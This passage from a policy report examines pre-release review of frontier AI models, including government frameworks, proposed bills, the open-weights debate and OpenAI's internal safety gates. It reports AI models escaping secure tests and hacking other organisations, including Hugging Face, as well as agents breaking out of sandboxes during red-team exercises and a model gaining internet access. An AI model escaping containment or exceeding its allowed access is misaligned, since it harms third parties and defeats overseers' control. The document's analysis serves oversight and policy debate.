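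The public waited 12 days for GPT-5.6, less than the 18 days that Anthropic's models were under restrictions. Because GPT-5.6 was checked before launch instead of afterwards, no customer lost a tool they already relied on. The staged release also gave the government and selected partners time to find problems while few people had access.

But OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the government had no published deadline. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, because Anthropic's models were still switched off on the day GPT-5.6 came out.

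### The framework nobody outside has read

The system the June order called for was due on 1 August. On 3 August, an official said it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

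Most of what is known about the framework comes from a leak. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. According to the report, officials test each model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it during the 30 days. If that is right, the framework affects internal deployment as well as release, which the order's text doesn't suggest. This account is secondhand, so it deserves some caution.

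The exemption for open-source models is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, since their developers can't switch them off after release the way Anthropic switched off its closed models. Perhaps officials thought that open models weren't yet capable enough to matter, or that there was little point in reviewing something soon to be public. The exemption also weakens the argument that government can bind every developer, since this government has apparently chosen not to try to bind those releasing open models.

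In September, a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out. A big developer can design a model and plan its launch around rules that a smaller rival can't see.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share models with foreign governments. The last point affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release.

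The White House doesn't appear to have published the framework since then. The main changes have been in Congress, where Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and new bills on pre-release review have appeared. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the administration has set dates for its separate, voluntary accord with AI companies.

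### Why critics call it licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to any company that declines to cooperate. Critics on the right largely agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

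The government's defence is that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and a company could in theory refuse a similar request. But refusing would probably be risky, because the Commerce Department can act first, and the company would have to challenge it in court while its product is offline. "Licensing" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6, at least, because OpenAI delayed the public launch at the government's request and went ahead once the government approved.

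This is a poor form of licensing for developers, though. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually look up the requirements and appeal against a refusal, but OpenAI had to wait without being able to do either.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it thinks Congress may need to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. It mainly fears favouritism. A president could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's, or delay approval for one company while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but a secret process would make such favouritism hard to detect.

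### What Brussels and Beijing can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a stronger legal power than the White House, though it doesn't approve models before launch. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model while it is still in training.

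The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict the model's availability on the EU market or have it withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. But a developer that has given notice doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the model can go on sale unless the Commission acts.

China comes closest to requiring government permission before an AI service launches. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The law calls this a filing instead of a licence, but in practice the provider submits its material to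 the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and can't launch the service until the national office accepts the material.

The Chinese rules mostly guard against different dangers from those debated in America and Europe. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the service's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Much of this concerns political content. A chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exclude models that a company uses only internally, so they don't cover the kind of testing during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

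| Power | Must the developer wait before launch? | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | No, in law; OpenAI waited in June 2026 | The developer may launch |
| US export-control letter | Only if the letter arrives first; Anthropic's came after launch | The model stays available |
| European Commission's powers under the AI Act | No | The model stays available |
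| China's filing and security assessment | Yes, for public services it covers | The service waits |

China's system shows that a government can require permission for a whole class of AI services while companies keep launching new ones. It doesn't show that requiring permission makes the public safer from catastrophic misuse, because its tests don't measure that risk. It is also an example of what critics fear, a government using its power over releases to control what people can say and read.

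### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She cares whether officials follow a process or merely keep their options open. She wants developers, customers and members of Congress to be able to answer her questions, which are a good test of the American system and of the bills that might replace it.

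The June order uses a classified test to decide which models are covered, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is. De Mooy thinks officials could keep the test secret and still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. For decades, export rules have similarly made public which strengths of encryption need a licence, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. A published limit on training compute would be easy to apply, but a developer could stay just below it, or make a smaller model much more capable with additional training that takes little compute. De Mooy would therefore use such a limit only to decide which models officials should look at more closely.

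Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have the Commerce Department write public regulations on which AI systems are covered. The reviews would examine whether a system could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would close the largest gap in the June order.

The order allows a review of "up to 30 days" but does not specify when that period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Gottheimer's bill comes close to this. It allows 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. If the government meets the deadline,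 the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, according to MeriTalk.

A developer might find even a 60-day review slow. If a company releases a major model about every 110 days, the review takes up more than half of the time between launches. An agency with too few testers would also let models through by failing to finish its reviews on time, and the public might assume that someone had checked them. The deadline protects people only if Congress also pays for enough staff to meet it.

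**Who gets early access?** De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had it by August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank that gets a strong model weeks before its competitors can fix security flaws in its software first, and can also start building products sooner. Researchers and small firms, which have nobody to lobby for them, are likely to miss out. The bills seem to pay less attention to this question than to the other four, perhaps because blocking a model looks more dramatic than giving a few favoured organisations early access.

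**What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** In June, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific details and didn't say how it could get its models back. De Mooy would require written reasons, a list of steps that would end the restriction, and an appeal to another authority. Anthropic's draft bill goes further by requiring a judge to agree before a suspension takes effect. That would protect a company against a vindictive administration, but it could delay a suspension by days in an emergency. Congress could avoid that delay by letting officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the evidence.

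Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy asks for public yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, and for prompt public notice whenever they restrict a model. These disclosures wouldn't reveal how to attack anything. They would also help the government, because customers have more reason to trust a model that passed review if they know that some models fail.

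### The bills in Congress

Most of the federal bills create ways to stop a dangerous model but don't require developers to ask permission before launching one. Under the FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, licensed private auditors would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

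The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill seems to miss most models at launch. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

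Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making an Energy Department evaluation a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update. Their bill and Gottheimer's are the ones that would put a federal check before launch.

| Proposal | Who acts | Before launch or afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews the model and makes recommendations | Before launch, and again after substantial changes |
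| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department evaluates the model | Before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, after an auditor's warning | At any time, once there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | At any time, once there is an imminent risk |

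Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The incoming Democratic majorities are likely to press for rules on frontier models, and some Republicans support such rules. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. A bill that replaced Trump's discretion with published rules would also need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

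## The case against requiring permission before release

People who oppose approval gates want Congress to pass none of the bills that would create them. In their view, a developer should be as free to publish a model as an author is to publish a book. An author who libels someone may have to pay damages afterwards, but no official reads the manuscript first. American lawyers call a ban before publication "prior restraint", and courts are much more suspicious of it than of a later penalty.

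On this view, courts, prosecutors and customers deal with harm after it happens. Suppose Halden, the invented developer with the leaky filter, releases its model on Monday and an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital can sue Halden, prosecutors can charge the attacker, and customers can switch to a rival. If nothing goes wrong, nobody has gone six weeks without a useful product. The Trump administration partly relies on this approach. Alongside its voluntary reviews, the June 2026 order prioritizes prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

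### Power over who may use advanced AI

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants safety to rest on a balance of power. He said he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). An approver who can hold back a model can also decide who gets it first, and early access to a very capable model would give those people an advantage over everyone else.

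Others with less to gain share part of this worry. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that a narrow group of officials increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on criteria that outsiders can't see. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute asked what could go wrong with a secret process for giving the government early access. Chilson accepts that officials may need to classify their tests, but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works.

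Published rules and a right of appeal would address much of what RUSI and Chilson object to. Zuckerberg's argument goes further, but it doesn't account for a company's freedom to keep its best model instead of publishing it. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta itself has spent much of the past year or so building models that it could keep proprietary and charge for. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) supports his aim but calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

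### A process that large companies can afford

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". Those companies would then have good reason to spend money to keep the rules in place.

Stout writes about bans and export controls, but any expensive approval process could have a similar effect. A $5 million review would barely affect a developer with $10 billion in sales, but a developer with $10 million in sales may give up.

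Many proposed rules would also require developers to control who uses their models, which a company can do if it keeps the model on its own computers but not if it publishes the weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that exemptions for cheap models don't solve this, because once an open model grows past the limit, its developer suddenly faces duties it has no clear way to meet.

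In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours testing only sufficiently capable models and welcomes proposals to exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption weakens the argument about incumbents, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. But a threshold that covers four companies today could cover fifty once training gets cheaper, so someone would have to keep raising it.

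Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI and Google signed a July letter supporting open weights and Anthropic didn't.

### What rivals abroad gain from a delay

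Zuckerberg argues that slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. The competition is close. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to Stout. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

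But a company that has to wait 30 days to release a model can use those days to train the next one. It mostly loses sales, and perhaps some of what it would have learned from its users. The Straits Times reports that American firms choose Chinese models because they are cheaper and perform well enough, so a month's wait for the most expensive American model probably wouldn't change many of those choices. China also makes its own companies wait before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

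Amodei would deal with foreign rivals by denying them advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The administration took a step in that direction on 16 November 2026 by restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Stout doubts that such controls do more than delay rivals. He cites a study of a 2007 American export rule in which Chinese imports fell at first, but the rule also led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents.

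### Forecasts of harm

AI Frontiers also argues that nobody understands the dangers well enough to justify restrictions. It says regulators should weigh how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. It says they should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce it enough. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI and that it was unclear whether AI would help hackers more than defenders.

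Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was approved, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, but an agency could update its tests without new legislation.

The evidence about hacking has changed a lot since August 2025, when AI Frontiers published its case and could claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. RUSI reports that, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model late that year to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure tests and hacked other organisations. Harm from biological weapons is still much harder to estimate.

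Poor forecasts can underestimate a model's danger as well as overestimate it. Uncertainty is a good reason to release a model and learn from the results if the developer can undo a mistake, but a developer can't undo the release of open weights.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or improve a filter after release. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those controls, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, sometimes very easily. Governments can still pressure companies that host the model, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. But nobody can recall every copy, so only a gate before publication could keep the model from everyone.

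Amodei concludes that testing before release must be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He also doubts that wide access to powerful models will always help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence could take years. Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, made a similar point to Time in 2024, saying that defenders have to succeed every time because an attacker has to get lucky only once.

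More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by 3 August. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable ability.

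Opponents of requiring permission have a good example in the July attack on Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models refused to help, so it used open models that it could run itself. This shows that crude filters can block the wrong people, but not that defenders need the newest model's weights on the day it launches. A developer could also give vetted security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions.

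The letter argues against prohibition, which Amodei doesn't propose, so the two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. They still have to settle what happens when an open model fails its tests. Amodei didn't answer this in his July statement. Anthropic's draft bill of October would let a judge suspend a dangerous model, but a suspension would prevent the harm from an open model only if the judge ordered it before the weights were published.

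Some developers compromise by publishing weights only for models weaker than their best. OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS models two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta promised in July 2025 to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Fortune (2025) reported. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for selective openness. AI Frontiers objects that this pattern leaves everyone dependent on a few companies for the best models, which it calls "digital feudalism". But the delay lets developers learn more about how such models go wrong, because people have often used closed models of similar ability for months before the weights come out.

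The critics' best reply is that a gate in one country won't stop a developer in another. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks such an agreement may be possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too. Until one exists, an American gate would delay American open models while Moonshot could publish its next model whenever it liked.

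### Whether the US framework exempts open models

Several reports from August 2026 support the leaked claim that the government's unpublished framework exempts open models, but they disagree about how far the exemption goes. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, which is narrower than exempting them from review before release.

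Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for models made by American companies. According to the Straits Times' sources, officials told companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models wouldn't face testing either. Mitchell's sources said officials also told industry that day that they might later extend the framework to open models.

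The exemption was therefore probably real in August and may have covered both American and Chinese models. But these accounts rely heavily on unnamed people, some of whom describe the same meeting, and outsiders can't check them against the secret text. The exemption also matters less than it seems to, because the reviews are voluntary for closed models too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If he is right, some people in the government also accept the argument about concentrated power.

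### Victims who can't trace the harm or collect damages

Liability fails when the damage is larger than the developer can pay, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster. Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them.

Suppose Halden publishes its weights and attackers use them to break into 10,000 small businesses, each of which loses $20,000, for a total of $200 million. If an investigator charges each business $50,000 to identify the model the attackers used, none of them has a reason to sue alone. They could share the cost by suing together, but they would then have to show that the same model was used in all the attacks. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, Halden pays $20 million for $200 million of damage.

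Courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages by ten in the cases that succeed. But this makes the other problem worse, because Halden would then owe $50 billion for a $5 billion disaster and go bankrupt after paying $40 billion.

Closed models make it easier to find someone to sue. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, whereas a stranger running a modified open model has no reason to come forward. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi sees value in having a liable party when a model does harm, and suspects that regulation is easier with a stable group of large developers. Criminal law also works poorly when attackers are anonymous or protected by a foreign state.

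Supporters of free release also disagree with each other about liability. AI Frontiers objects to state laws that would hold developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models, because open developers can't control what others do or predict what they might owe. The objection is fair, but if open developers need no permission and aren't liable for misuse, victims can sue only the attacker, who may have no money.

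AI Frontiers replies that developers aren't the only defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Stout would put more responsibility on companies that provide access to models, since they can see how customers behave and can often stop abuse most cheaply. That works when the model runs on a company's servers, but not when attackers run it on their own computers, because no provider is involved.

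None of this compensates people for a catastrophe, and the other defences would have to work the first time. Critics of requiring permission can answer that giving governments control over AI could also be hard to reverse. That is a serious reply, but it is a stronger reason to limit the approver's powers than to have no gate, at least for open models that might help someone start a pandemic.

### What the critics would accept instead

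Few of these critics want developers to release systems without telling anyone. AI Frontiers would let developers decide whether to release a system but would accept, if necessary, a law requiring them to get an outside evaluation first, share the findings with a government institute so that officials have warning, and write down the reasons for their decision.

Zuckerberg wants the government to examine models midway through training instead of when they are ready for release, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘개방형 AI’ 복귀 메타, “초인공지능 독점 안 돼” 오픈AI·앤트로픽 직격*. This could give officials time to prepare without delaying a launch, although a model can gain dangerous abilities later in training. Zuckerberg also accepts a check within Meta, whose independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

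| Who proposes it | What they would accept | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Outside evaluation, shared findings and a written decision | The developer |
| Zuckerberg | Government examination during training; criteria approved by Meta's board | The developer; the board's power to block a model is unclear |
| Stout | Better security and monitoring by companies that provide access | The developer |
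| Manhattan Institute | Independent risk evaluation, in exchange for protection from competition law | The evaluator, for companies that take the deal |

The last of these comes from the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. AI companies want legal protection so that they can cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed an independent evaluation. The deal is voluntary, but for companies that accept it, the evaluation is an approval gate.

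In 2025 the administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, Axios reported. In November 2026, officials were considering requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. Disclosure would help customers avoid a model they distrust, but it would not protect other people from attacks carried out with that model.

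Neither AI Frontiers nor Stout proposes compulsory insurance, although it would fit their view well. An insurer could pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt, and would charge more for a riskier release. But insurers would probably cap payouts for the largest disasters or refuse to cover them. If the law required insurance before release, insurers would become the approvers, because a developer that couldn't buy it couldn't publish its model.

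## Do gates inside companies hold under commercial pressure?

Critics of company gates cite launches that went ahead on schedule despite an objection, while defenders cite models and training runs that a company stopped at its own expense. Only some of these cases test a gate properly, namely those in which a safety concern conflicted with a deadline, competition or a lot of money.

Most of the cases on both sides involve OpenAI, perhaps because so many of its current and former staff have talked to reporters. Its leaders have accepted in principle that safety may delay releases. In May 2024, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they weren't sure when their more capable models would reach the company's safety bar, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They were replying to Jan Leike,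 who had just resigned as co-leader of a team working on long-term dangers and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major new models before the public could use them. In 2022, Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 to answer some Bing search users in India without asking the board first.

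The public heard about this test from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024, he and other current and former employees accused OpenAI of recklessness and secrecy in a New York Times story that NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo told the Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later confirmed that a small fraction of Bing users had received results from an early version of the model, and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

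Microsoft's admission makes this the best-established case of a company bypassing a gate. Nobody asked for approval before the test, so nobody had to overrule the approver. OpenAI's directors weren't told either, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025). They learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

In 2023, OpenAI's executives disagreed about whether the same gate applied to GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need the joint board's approval. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he hadn't said that.

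This case is weaker evidence than the Indian test. Altman may have misunderstood something a lawyer told him, and the law firm that later reviewed his dismissal concluded that his conduct didn't require his removal. There was also a reasonable argument for exempting an update to a model the board had already approved. But if a company can call each new model an update, its safety board will have very little to review, so the executive who wants to launch a model shouldn't decide what counts as an update.

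### One week to test GPT-4o

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place by the spring of 2024, the Preparedness team tested a model and company leaders decided whether to release it. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early test of this system. In July, the Washington Post reported that the team had squeezed its tests into one week to meet the launch date.

According to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, one person familiar with the launch complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe. The person added, "We basically failed at the process."

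OpenAI had a fairly good answer. A representative said he realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders, according to Sun Journal. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so it could start testing quickly when the final model arrived. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

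The party proves little, since companies have to book venues in advance. The fallback plan also took some pressure off the testers, because they could reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But it helped only with dangers they could find within a week, and no result would have extended the testing. OpenAI's system card, published on 8 August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the framework allowed release. OpenAI may well have made the right decision, but outsiders had to wait almost three months to read its reasons.

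### Short tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, which made the week of testing for GPT-4o look less unusual. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, while one person testing o3, which OpenAI released that month, had less than a week. OpenAI's leaders still made the release decisions, as they had with GPT-4o.

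OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can explain much of the difference, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight that would have taken a team weeks. But it can't replace all of the lost time. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

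Outsiders also had trouble checking whether companies had finished their tests before launch. In 2025, three developers released well-known models without publishing safety reports alongside them. Each company's own leadership controlled the release.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Answer from the developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The first release was experimental, and Google had already run safety tests |
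| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate system card | GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser to xAI said it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google and xAI may have had all their results on launch day and taken weeks to write them up. But a company under pressure can put off a report more easily than a product, and by the time the report appears, nobody can use it to argue for delaying the launch.

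Google and OpenAI both said, in effect, that the usual practice didn't apply to the model in question, as Altman had reportedly done with GPT-4 Turbo. Their labels may have been accurate, but the public learns little about a model's risk from the word "experimental" when many people can already use it.

### The warnings that executives set aside in 2026

The most direct evidence of a company putting its schedule first comes from a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted. The Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the July attack on Hugging Face and were told the tests had to finish in time for the launches.

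The employees questioned the conditions of tests that were already running, rather than objecting at a formal approval gate, and the executives could carry on. According to employees, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman wasn't closely involved. Staff also asked for months about flaws in software the company used to manage safety, and said managers brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly.

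OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri defended the company's commitment to safety but recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had seen some of the messages, so its story is based on more than unhappy employees' memories.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a different reason for not monitoring the model that escaped. He said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Both explanations can be true. An executive with a launch date to meet has a motive to think a model is fairly harmless, and will then see little reason to delay the launch to watch it more closely.

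Schedules can't explain everything, though. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. No launch depended on the answer, but Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests, which suggests that the whole industry was bad at containing models, whether or not companies were rushing.

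### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, only weeks after the attack.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had repeated the Financial Times report without asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its story when The Next Web updated its own on 18 August.

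The two sides mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The arrangement may be older than the headlines implied, since a spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams, with governance brought together under the Safety Advisory Group.

A reorganisation could still weaken a gate. If one specialist thinks a model is barely acceptable on hacking and another thinks the same about biology, somebody has to decide whether to release a model that is barely acceptable on both. Jain or the advisory group could make that decision. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, and Heidecke was among several senior people who had recently left. But neither report identifies a launch that went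 ahead because of the change, so this is weak evidence that a gate failed.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, knew its release process unusually well. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

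In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted protections closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

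OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Someone who has worked on 12 launches can recognise a pattern that a person who objected to one launch can't. But Robinson described a faulty culture more than a particular bad decision, which makes it hard to say which gate failed. Part of his complaint would stand even if every gate had worked as written, because under iterative deployment an approver can follow the rules, take as long as necessary and still release a model with problems that users will discover.

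### Training pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's reply refers to some expensive pauses. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, Fortune (2026) reported.

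OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will continue. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it watches, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI denied that the August measures were simply a reaction to the attack and said they were part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is partly convincing, because OpenAI had announced on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, which gave it a separate reason to stop work. But the attack was already public by then, so we can't tell whether the same finding would have stopped as much work in June.

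The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences with teams of AI agents. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. Even so, the discoveries suggest that the pause had practical value, because the company found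 flaws that its models could have used if training had continued.

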